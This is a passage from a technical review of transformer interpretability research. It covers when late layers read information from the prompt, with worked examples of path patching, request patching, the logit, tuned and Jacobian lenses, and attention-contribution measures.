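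With 1,000 ordinary tokens of length 1 and a marker of length 1,000, $c$ is 1,000 and $p_1$ is at least 0.999. The bound holds whatever the other 1,000 vectors contain. A layer can therefore count as highly compressed while the vector at "Italy" has lost nothing, and a late head could still find the country there. (The model rescales each position separately before attention, so the marker's size doesn't drown out the rest.)

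Su (2026), in *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, found the same three phases in a standard model of about 450 million parameters. Su uses a turning point in the similarity between tokens' vectors to place the start of refinement about two thirds of the way up the model. Su also reports that attention entropy rises suddenly as the sinks fade, although this model has rotary embeddings. This rise is hard to reconcile with a shift to sharp, local heads, unless entropy was very low in the sink-dominated layers and remained well below the level of broad mixing after it rose.

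Su's other models suggest that the phases result from the standard design and that a transformer can work without them. One version has gates that can shrink a head's output directly, which reduces the head's need for an attention sink. In this version, the first token's average share of attention fell from 25.8% to 0.9%, and the compression phase nearly disappeared. The model also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 14.64 instead of 14.79.

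### A late fetch, step by step

The best-known example of selective late reading comes from a very small model, the 12-layer GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because new findings can be compared with this earlier work.

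Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a prompt and replaced one head's output with its output on a similar prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen later component. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, that route mattered. They number layers from 0, so layer 11 is the last.

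1. At the second "John", certain heads attend to the first "John" and record the position of the repeated name.
2. At "to", the answer position, four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy that record.
3. The record enters the queries of three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, and lowers their scores for both mentions of "John". They give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59.
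4. The name movers copy the name they attend to into the residual stream at "to", and the output step turns it into a high score for "Mary".

Over 100,000 such prompts, the correct name led the repeated one by 3.56 logits on average, or odds of about 35 to 1.

Step 3 explains why this reading happens late. The name movers attend to "Mary" because it isn't the repeated name, and they can't select it on that basis until the heads in layers 7 and 8 have supplied information about the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues patched those four heads' contribution to the queries, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

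A change to the prompt supports the same explanation. If the model selects the name that occurs only once, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence named John instead, the share was 0.4%.

The name movers fetch something close to the word itself. Wang and colleagues took the vectors at the names after the first layer's feed-forward part and passed them through these heads' matrices and the output step. The right name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So a late head can fetch a plain word as well as a result that earlier layers prepared, as it might at "Italy".

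This seems to be a first reading that happens late, since none of the 26 heads in the full circuit has to bring "Mary" to the answer position before layer 9. When every other head's output was replaced by an average, the model kept 87% of its normal lead. The account is incomplete, though. A search for counterexamples found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that directly affected the output didn't attend to either name.

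Removing late heads may change the output little even if those heads normally fetch information from the input. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in the circuit, the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Two other late heads, in layers 10 and 11, lower the score of the name they attend to. In other settings, late heads copy false examples from the prompt.

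### Moving a request from one prompt to another

One circuit in one small model is limited evidence for a general view. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) looked for the same division of labour in 18 models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included translation, code, factual recall and questions about stories. Each task gave the model a context and a request to answer from it, such as "What is the city of the story?"

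They took the vector at the answer position after some layer of one prompt and inserted it at the same layer of another. Suppose the first prompt asks for the city and tells of Alice in Rome, while the second asks for the main character and tells of Bob in Paris. There are three informative outcomes:

| Patched model's answer | What the inserted vector held |
|---|---|
| "Bob" | Nothing yet that affects the answer |
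| "Paris" | The request for a city, without the city |
| "Rome" | The finished answer |

In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the model still gave the second prompt's answer when the patch was made before layer 13, and it gave the first prompt's answer when the patch was made after layer 27. When the patch was made around layers 15 and 16, the model applied the first prompt's request to the second prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. Variengien and Winsor call this request patching.

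The middle outcome is strong evidence about when the model reads the city. At layer 16, the inserted vector replaced everything the answer position had gathered from the second story, but the model still answered "Paris", so it must have read the city from the story's part of the prompt in later layers. If the answer position had already picked up "Rome" from the first story by layer 16, some of that should have appeared in the output. It therefore probably held no usable answer at that depth, and the later layers were reading the city for the first time.

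Request patching worked well in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task studied. In all 106, the model was at least 70% accurate before patching. Patching counted as working well if the patched model's probability for the expected answer was at least 70% of an unpatched model's probability for a correct answer. Request patching even worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after.

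Variengien and Winsor use "late" for everything after the request has formed, and in most models request patching worked somewhere between 40% and 80% of the depth. In Pythia-2.8b the fetch takes place between layers 16 and 27, which run from the middle third of the model into the last. Little is left for the final five layers to fetch. This helps to explain why Ben-Artzy and Schwartz still got the right capital when they scrambled the earlier tokens in the last 30% of the layers.

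Individual heads were less consistent than the overall pattern. In Pythia-2.8b, one head in layer 22 contributed to the answer when the city was Cusco but did very little for other cities. Averaging its effect over many prompts would make that head look unimportant. An experiment that cuts links therefore has to cut them across a whole layer or record the effect on each prompt separately.

Variengien and Winsor also used the separation to correct errors caused by misleading text. They added text to stories that pushed the model towards a wrong city, in one case a Russian sentence repeated seven times. Accuracy in Pythia-12b fell to 15.5%. They then inserted the request vector from a single clean prompt, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. The later layers could still read the misleading text, but with a clean request they mostly retrieved the right word.

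### Content that takes time to prepare

A fetch can happen late even when the request is simple, because the content may not be ready earlier. In "The capital city of Wales is called", the vector at "Wales" doesn't initially contain "Cardiff". Earlier layers add such associations at the word's own position, as Geva and colleagues showed with "Iron Man", and a head that reads from that position too soon would miss them.

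An informal comparison on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL fits this view. It added noise to one word in each of about 40 prompts, then restored the clean vectors one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the noised word's vector helps only while later positions still have to read it, and after that, restoring the last position's vector helps. This switch was centred around layer 30 for factual prompts like the one about Wales, but came at about layers 10 to 15 for memorised text.

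The layer also depended on the kind of memorised text. Strings such as ".co.uk" or the digits of pi moved at around layers 7 to 13, and stock English phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia" at around layers 15 to 22. The difference may be due to confidence rather than the preparation of content. GPT-2 XL is more confident about memorised strings than about facts, and with so few prompts it is hard to separate the effect of confidence from that of the type of recall. The amount of noise also affects how sharp such a handover looks.

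### Questions that depend on other questions

To answer "What was the population of Chicago when the Great Fire happened?" a reader has to find the year of the fire before looking for the population in that year. If late reading happens only after the model has worked out what to look for, the model should attend to the passage about the fire in earlier layers than to the passage about the population.

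Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), whose paper *AttentionRetriever* uses this example, found such an ordering in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. They used MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions break down into two to four smaller ones, and ranked each document's paragraphs in every layer by the attention they received from the question. Earlier layers ranked the paragraph for the independent sub-question relatively high, while later layers favoured the paragraphs for sub-questions that depended on it. The layers with the most accurate rankings were mostly in the second half of the model.

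Fu and colleagues built a document search system from the attention in the best layers, adding a conventional text-similarity score and a step that links passages through the people and places they mention. It outperformed existing search models on long documents. But such a system can work even if the model doesn't use what it attends to. Fu and colleagues did not intervene in the attention, so their result doesn't establish that the answer depends on the late layers' reading of the input. They also inferred the shift from a smooth curve fitted to rankings that vary a good deal from layer to layer. And they took the strongest attention from any token of the question, so the reading they measured might not happen at the answer position.

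The ordering also fits the possibility that Fact Retrospection is a late first use of some facts rather than a second look at them.

### Attention that delivers a choice

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) intervened on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers numbered from 0. They gave the model prompts that stated a goal, such as "cook a warm dinner for the family", and asked whether the goal was short-term or long-term. They paired each prompt with one whose goal had the opposite answer, such as becoming a top chef. For the 160 of 200 pairs that the model classified correctly, they patched vectors between the runs on the two prompts.

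The information moved through the prompt in stages. Patching the words of the goal affected the answer in layers 0 to 19, and patching the question's words "short-term or long-term" affected it in layers 12 to 26. Patching the answer position had no measurable effect up to layer 19. Between layers 20 and 27, it restored an increasing share of the original answer's lead, from under 10% to roughly 80%.

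Rios-Sialer and colleagues also patched only the attention output at the answer position. Layers 21, 24, 26 and 30 stood out. The last three are in the final third of the model, and each alone restored roughly a third of the lead. The strongest feed-forward layer had less than half the effect of the strongest attention layer. These late layers receive information from other positions that affects the choice, which a pure consolidation view would not predict.

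The late heads may not be reading the goal, however. By layer 20 the words "cook a warm dinner" had largely stopped mattering, so the heads are probably reading a result that the model has already computed at the question's words or at the formatting tokens after them. Patching an attention output doesn't show which position the output came from, so the late layers could be reading from a formatting token that acts as a relay.

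Layer 24 was also the most important attention layer in a different task, in which the model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. This makes it less likely that the layer merely responds to ambitious words like "top" or "master", which were more common in the long-term goals. But the model didn't use the deadline reliably. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that when only the six-month option could pay out in time, the model still chose the ten-year one about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options.

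Models that write out their reasoning before they answer show a different pattern. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three smaller models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. In each model, they identified the ten attention heads in which the final answer's tokens attended most to the reasoning. These heads were mainly in layers 8 to 16 of 32 in R1-Llama-8B, 14 to 22 of 28 in R1-Qwen-7B and 12 to 20 of 28 in R1-Qwen-1.5B. As the answer progressed, the attention of many of these heads moved through the reasoning, from its beginning towards the point where the model began to check itself. Answer tokens attended relatively little to the original question, but the question was also much shorter than the reasoning and further from the answer.

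Changing the internal vectors at key reasoning tokens could flip the answer, so the answer depends causally on those vectors. It makes sense that this reading happens mostly in the middle layers if the written reasoning has already selected the relevant information. Producing a token of the final answer often requires only copying the next piece of the written solution, which an attention head can find without a long chain of earlier computation.

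### What makes a task call for late reading

The table puts these cases on a common scale. The percentages are approximate and come from different methods: path patching for the first row, attention weights for the reasoning trace, and patching or restoring whole vectors for the others.

| Task | Model | Depth at which the information moves |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the name that isn't repeated | GPT-2 small | 75–90% |
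| Finding an item in a story | Pythia-2.8b | 50–85% |
| Classifying a goal as short- or long-term | Qwen3-4B | 55–80% |
| Recalling a fact | GPT-2 XL | 50–75% |
| Writing an answer after written reasoning | Three distilled R1 models | 25–80% |
| Completing a stock phrase | GPT-2 XL | 30–45% |
| Completing a memorised string | GPT-2 XL | 15–30% |

Models read the input latest when a search depends on the result of an earlier step, as with the repeated name. Variengien and Winsor's comparison of tasks within a single study also gives the prediction some support. The request formed earliest when the model only had to continue a repeated pattern of letters, where the request is essentially to copy the previous few tokens. It formed in deeper layers when the model had to interpret a question.

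Having several candidates to choose from probably matters too. In Yan's addition problems every digit counts, so the model doesn't have to select and can collect everything as soon as it is ready. In a story with a city, a character and a profession, collecting early would mean carrying all three. This is a guess, because no study here varied the number of candidates while keeping the request the same.

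Csordás and colleagues' results on mathematics problems suggest that difficulty is a poor predictor of whether late layers re-read the input. A problem can be hard because it involves large numbers or rare knowledge, and neither makes one lookup depend on the result of another.

The main exception to the pattern is Llama 2 70B, the largest model that Variengien and Winsor tested. In this 80-layer model, request patching worked best at layers 39 to 43 on every task, including the simple letter patterns. They could not tell whether the model's size or its architecture was responsible. If size is the reason, the link between task and depth may be weaker in today's much larger models than in the small ones tested.

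## Is the answer already settled before the last layers?

Re-reading the question at layer 29 of 32 can change a model's answer only if the answer isn't already settled by that layer. On the consolidation view, it usually is. On the other two views, the answer depends, at least sometimes, on what the late layers bring in. To test this, researchers estimate which word the model favours at each layer. They use three tools, called lenses, which can give different layers for the same decision.

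### The logit lens

The logit lens exploits the fact that the residual stream is a running sum. The final vector at the answer position is the vector after some layer $l$ plus everything the later layers add:

$$x_n^{L} = x_n^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\left(a_n^{k} + m_n^{k}\right)$$

To get a prediction at layer $l$, the lens treats the sum on the right as zero and applies the model's output step to what remains:

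$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_n^{l}) = \mathrm{Norm}(x_n^{l})\,W_U$$

Norm is the rescaling that models apply before the output step, and the softmax follows as usual. In the blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method on GPT-2 and found that the middle layers often held a fair guess at the next word.

This example uses an invented four-layer model that answers the question about Italy. Each vector has two numbers, the vector at the answer position starts at (0, 0), and there is no rescaling. The unembedding matrix has the columns (0, 2) for "The", (2, 1) for "Milan" and (3, −1) for "Rome". The vector (1, 1) gives "Milan" a score of 1·2 + 1·1 = 3.

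| Layer | Layer adds | Vector | Scores: The, Milan, Rome | Probabilities: The, Milan, Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2, 1, −1 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2, 3, 2 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 0, 4, 6 | 0.002, 0.119, 0.879 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (2, −1) | −2, 3, 7 | 0.000, 0.018, 0.982 |

With $t(l)$ for the lens's top token at layer $l$, the settling layer is

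$$s = \min\{\,l : t(k) = t(L)\ \text{for all } k \ge l\,\}$$

Here $s$ is 3. The settling layer can come later than the layer where the final answer first ranks highest. If "Rome" took the lead at layer 10 of a larger model, lost it at layer 12 and regained it for good at layer 20, the settling layer would be 20.

### When the lens reads the wrong coordinates

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores information in the form the output step expects. Suppose layer 3 of the invented model stored its two numbers in reverse order and layer 4 swapped them back. The vector after layer 3 would be (0, 2), which gives scores of 4 for "The", 2 for "Milan" and −2 for "Rome". It would contain the same information as before, but the settling layer would move from 3 to 4.

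In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the 32 layers in GPT-Neo-2.7B. They also found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token at that position.

The lens also gives some tokens too much probability on every prompt and others too little. This bias arises because the lens sets to zero any roughly constant vector that later layers add, which a model can come to rely on. To measure the bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared them with the average of the final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model differed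 from those of one about 75 times larger by only 0.0068 bits.

A late settling layer can therefore mean that the model computed the answer late, or that it computed the answer earlier and converted it into output form late. In an example from nostalgebraist, the prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to the last word, which GPT-2 had to predict. "Plasma" became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers, while at the position of the first "plasma" the word stayed unusually visible throughout the layers. This looks like a late attention head copying a rare word from the prompt, which is nostalgebraist's tentative explanation. But an earlier head could also have copied the word in a form that the lens can't decode.

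### The tuned lens and its trap

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, learns a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x_n^{l}) = \mathrm{Norm}\left(x_n^{l}A_l + b_l\right)W_U$$

The matrix $A_l$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. In the invented model with reversed numbers, $A_3$ would swap them back. The vector $b_l$ approximates what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and adjusted $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the lens's probabilities were as close as possible to the model's final ones. The resulting lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth.

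The tuned lens, however, is trained on the model's final outputs, so it can learn to predict them before the model computes them. Suppose that at layer 10 of 32 the answer position holds "Italy" and "capital", and that the feed-forward part of layer 20 combines them into "Rome". A lens trained on enough text can learn to raise the score of "Rome" whenever a vector contains "Italy", and the scores of all capital cities whenever it contains "capital". Together, these adjustments rank "Rome" first at layer 10, ten layers before the model computes it.

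Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They removed the directions that most affected the lens's output and found that these tended to affect the model's output too. This rules out a lens that relies on irrelevant patterns, but a lens that takes a shortcut from "Italy" to "Rome" would also pass the test, because the model's output depends on "Italy" too.

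The logit lens therefore tends to place the decision too late, and the tuned lens too early. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* used the logit lens to measure the share of late-settling tokens, which varied widely between models. These shares may partly reflect how late each model converts its vectors into output form.

### The Jacobian lens

A third lens, from July 2026, replaces the learned correction with a measured one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change to a vector at layer $l$ changes the final vectors at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that lists such effects. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

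$$(J_l)_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t',j}}{\partial x^{l}_{t,i}}\right],\ t' \ge t, \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(x_t^{l}) = \mathrm{Norm}\left(x_t^{l}J_l\right)W_U$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average change in the $j$-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the $i$-th number at layer $l$. If $J_l$ left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the same as the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers.

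This lens has an advantage over the tuned lens because it isn't trained to match the final answer. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently evaluating 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "nine" high and, at later layers, "seven". Gurnee and colleagues report that on prompts with silent intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to show the eventual output instead of those steps.

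They also tested whether the model uses what the lens displays. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five in 88% of trials.

The Jacobian lens is a poor choice, though, for finding the layer where a model settles on its next token. It measures what a vector disposes the model to say now or at any later point, so its top token at a middle layer may not be a candidate for the next word. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed coherent concepts from about 38% to 92% of the depth, but its agreement with the actual next token rose sharply only in the last few layers. A settling layer computed from the lens would therefore come very late on almost any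 text. The lens also covers only concepts that have a single token, and its output in the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't rule out that those layers hold content the lens fails to detect.

One of their experiments finds the depth at which a model resolves an ambiguous input, without using a lens. They blended the embeddings of two countries and placed the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the vector at that position shifted gradually as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. So a model can settle on one meaning of an ambiguous word, at that word's own position, long before the late layers could re-read it.

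### What a settled answer leaves open

Even when the settling layer is early, the late layers may still read the input, since they can widen the lead of the answer already on top. A wider lead makes other answers less likely to appear when the program samples its words. In the four-layer example, it would print "Milan" about 12% of the time without layer 4 and about 2% with it. If attention to "Italy" supplied what layer 4 adds, that reading would come too late to meet the working definition of re-reading, but users could still notice its effect.

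A late change in the top word also doesn't prove that the model re-read the input. When the top word changes at layer 30, a feed-forward part may have changed it using only what the answer position already held, as when LLaVA-1.5 replaced the name on a shop sign with "The" to begin a full sentence. Applying a lens between the layer's attention and feed-forward parts would show which one made the change. If it was the attention part, the new information could still have come from a relay token or from the answer position itself.

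In another case, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence about the painting. After the model had written "crook", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers. In the final layers, "edly", the next piece of the word, took its place. A late head may have fetched "edly" from the original sentence, but there is little need to, because "edly" is easy to predict after "hung crook". "Orange" can drop from first place without any rereading, since the vector now has to produce a different word.

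Their injection experiments show where the model can transfer a concept between positions. They added a concept such as "lightning" to the vectors of the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The model usually named the concept when it came to report it, and not earlier in the reply. In one version of the test, it reported the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% when they switched off the 1% of attention heads best suited to passing such content between positions. Switching off random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate. Most of the selected heads were in the first half of the 38%–92% band, well before the final layers turn a concept into a word.

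### How late real answers settle

How long a prediction stays open depends heavily on the kind of word. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which have 32 layers each. They recorded the average layer at which the model's final choice first reached the top:

| Predicted token | Model | Average layer, of 32 |
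|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | Both | About 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | Both | Close to 20 |
| Fact with a one-token answer | Pythia-6.9B | 15 |
| Fact with a one-token answer | Llama-3-8B | 20 |
| First token of a three-token fact | Pythia-6.9B | 27 |
| Second token of the same fact | Pythia-6.9B | 20 |
| Third token of the same fact | Pythia-6.9B | 12 |

These figures record first arrivals, so predictions may settle in later layers, though Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they recorded the last time a token crossed each rank. A study that averages over every word of a long answer will mostly measure easy words. If late reading occurs, the first word of a name is better to examine than the last. Because a tuned lens tends to give layers that are too early, the result of layer 27 is fairly strong evidence that the first token of a three-token fact can remain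 undecided in the last third of the layers.

Gupta and colleagues call the overall process "guess, then refine". At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most common in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. The model later replaced roughly 80% of these common first guesses. The researchers argue that the model guesses frequent words until attention has gathered enough context.

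However, the guesses may come partly from the lens rather than the model. A probe trained to match final outputs does best by predicting common words when its input vector contains little useful information. In the same early layers, the logit lens shows mostly rare tokens, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode those layers. To test for a bias towards common words, they retrained the tuned lens with the training weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent guess in the early layers. This is evidence against a simple frequency bias, but it does not test whether the lens predicts answers the model has not yet computed.

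When the options were fixed, the answer settled in later layers. On four-way multiple-choice questions, Pythia-6.9B ranked A, B, C and D as the top candidates within the first half of its layers, then kept switching between them. On sentiment questions, "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer, whatever the final answer.

Gupta and colleagues supported the first half of this account with activation patching. They took the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a multiple-choice question. After an early insertion, the model still answered with one of the four letters, so it must have collected the options from the prompt after that layer. After a later insertion, it answered "positive" or "negative", so the vector at that layer determined the kind of answer. However, Gupta and colleagues did not record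 whether the answer fit the sentiment question or the multiple-choice text. The vector could have contained a finished answer, or only a request for sentiment that the model then applied to the new text, as Variengien and Winsor's models did with the request for a city.

### Family stories with a controlled number of steps

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tested whether models settle on an answer in later layers when the question is harder. Its prompts were short family stories that end just before a relation word. In one, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The researchers varied the number of relations the model had to combine from 2 to 10, and applied the logit lens to models with up to 14 billion parameters. They chose it over the tuned lens because they wanted to know how close a vector already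 was to yielding the answer, not what it would become after further processing.

In every model, the lens first gave high probability to family words as a group about two thirds of the way through the layers. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on short chains began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. This qualifies the finding of Csordás and colleagues that harder problems do not use later layers. The family stories control difficulty more tightly and need only a single-token answer, so they may reveal an effect that averaging over long answers would hide.

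The study also used patching, which can show when an answer is fixed without relying on a lens. The researchers changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's prediction changed. They then restored the original vector at one position and one layer. If restoring it at the answer position at layer 20 brings the old prediction back completely, nothing the later layers read from the altered story affects the prediction. In longer stories, information about the changed relation generally left its own position at an earlier layer. It also reached the answer position earlier on average, although this did not hold for stories with more varied relations. The pretrained models seem to begin combining information sooner when there is more to combine, which leaves them layers to refine the answer. Each of these comparisons used at most 30 stories.

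In almost all models, the probability of the family words then fell again near the output and spread over more alternatives. Refinement alone would not predict this drop, and Lad and colleagues' sharpening stage would predict the reverse. The researchers who observed the drop suggest the last layers may be correcting overconfidence, an effect that earlier work found in factual recall.

Phi-4-Reasoning was an extreme case. On the ten-step stories, the lens showed up to 50% accuracy in the middle layers, but the model's final accuracy was 10%, often because its top token was a row of underscores. The researchers attribute this partly to the absence of the chat format used in the model's later training. If so, the last layers replaced some correct answers partly because of formatting, and nothing suggests that they re-read the story.

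### Late heads that copy false labels

*Overthinking the Truth*, by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), reports the clearest early case of late layers using material from the prompt to overturn an answer. They gave older models, such as the 28-layer GPT-J, up to 40 labelled examples and then a new item to classify. In some prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way. A toy version labelled tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then asked about beet.

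On nearly all of 14 real datasets, GPT-J's logit-lens accuracy was similar with true and false labels for about the first 13 layers, then diverged. On all but one dataset, when the labels were false, stopping after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking.

To find out which part of the late layers was responsible, they zeroed the output of the attention heads, the feed-forward parts, or both. The table shows average accuracy in percent with false labels.

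| Model | Layers affected | Intact | Without attention | Without feed-forward | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 17–28 of 28 | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT2-XL | 31–48 of 48 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 33–44 of 44 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, removing late attention recovered as much accuracy as removing the late layers altogether, while removing the late feed-forward parts recovered almost none. In GPT-NeoX-20B, removing late attention recovered no accuracy. The four results for that model are indistinguishable, given a standard error of about 1.5 points on each.

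Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. They picked the five strongest using only the toy dataset. Removing these five, about 1% of all heads, narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with true and false labels by 38.9% on average over the 14 real datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were true. Removing five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the true label's.

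This is much better evidence of late reading than a changing lens prediction, because the intervention isolates attention and the selected heads attend to particular words in the prompt. It also shows that testing only ordinary prompts can hide late reading. With true labels, GPT-J scored 65.5% intact and 64.5% without its late attention. Those scores alone would suggest that the late heads contribute nothing, but those heads were reading labels that agreed with the answer the model already had.

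It is less certain that the heads were re-reading the input. Halawi and colleagues suggest that only after the middle layers does a label's vector contain information about whether the label fits its example, so a head could not have fetched that information sooner. The model probably used the labels earlier, at least to determine which answers were allowed, but nobody measured whether it then stopped using them. Removing late attention shrank the gap between GPT-J's performance with true and false labels only from 28 points to 17, so more than half of the false labels' influence reached the answer by other routes.

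### Taking away attention or feed-forward parts at each depth

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) make the same separation for ordinary text in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*. They removed either all attention outputs or all feed-forward outputs from a chosen layer to the end of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. For the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", they recorded how the intact model's top prediction ranked after the removal and how much the prediction's entropy changed. Entropy is higher when the model is less certain.

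| Removed from layer | Rank without attention | Entropy change | Rank without feed-forward | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.09 | 112 | 1.44 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.31 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 13 | 6 | 0.56 | 2 | 5.03 |
| 17 | 2 | 0.39 | 1 | 4.53 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.09 | 2 | 2.16 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.86 |

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the choice of word depends more directly on the feed-forward parts than on attention. Their results support this for removals that begin in the early layers, but are more mixed for the upper half. When attention was removed from the last third, from layer 17 on, the original word lost first place. When the feed-forward parts were removed from the same layers, it kept first place, but the model's certainty changed drastically. On this prompt, late attention still had some effect on which word won, while the feed-forward parts mainly determined by how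 much. But a very small change in the scores can move a word from first to second place, and the paper reports only two prompts in detail.

The second prompt was "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". They removed attention at every position except the last and examined the predictions after two of the affected words. With attention removed from layer 17 on, the entropy of the prediction rose from 4.66 to 6.09 after "symbolic" but fell from 2.07 to 1.44 after "recognition". So late attention made the model more certain after "symbolic" and less certain after "recognition". Neither change has to come from re-reading, because removing a head's output also removes whatever the head took from its own position.

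## What attention maps and ablations can prove

In the vision-language models that Wu and colleagues studied, attention to the image rose again in the late layers, but removing the image there hardly lowered the scores. Part of the dispute comes from this mismatch between attention maps and ablations. A head can attend heavily to the prompt without getting anything useful from it. An ablation can also hurt performance when the layer reads nothing, or leave it unchanged when the layer reads a lot.

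### Attention weight and contribution

For each position $j$, a head at position $i$ adds $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ to the stream, where $\tilde v_j = v_jW_O$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix. Suppose a late head at the question mark gives "Italy" 60% of its attention and its own position the other 40%. The numbers below are invented. The output step is the same as in the previous section's four-layer model, so the lead of "Rome" over "Milan" equals the first number of the vector minus twice the second. At the head's own position, $\tilde v$ is (1, −0.5) in every row.

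| $\tilde v$ at "Italy" | Attention to "Italy" | What the head adds from "Italy" | Share of the head's output | Effect on the lead of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.04, −0.02) | 60% | (0.024, −0.012) | 6% | 0.05 |
| (2, 1) | 60% | (1.2, 0.6) | 79% | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 60% | (1.2, −0.6) | 75% | 2.4 |

The attention map is the same in all three rows. In the first row, the value at "Italy" is so small that the head adds almost nothing from it. In the second row, "Italy" supplies most of the head's output, but that output raises the logits of "Rome" and "Milan" by 3 each, so it doesn't help the model choose between them.

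The fourth column uses a measure that Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, introduced:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $o_i$ is the head's total output. The shares add up to one, and a share is negative when a token's vector points against the rest. An older measure, from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), takes the length of $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ and ignores its direction. The last column is the direct contribution to the answer's lead:

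$$\alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j\cdot(u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Milan}})$$

where $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for token $w$. (In a real model, the rescaling before the output step has to be included.) Only this measure separates the second row from the third, but it can miss a reading. If a head fetches "Italy" and a feed-forward part two layers later turns that into "Rome", the head's direct contribution to "Rome" may be zero. The measure is therefore most reliable in the last few layers, where little processing remains.

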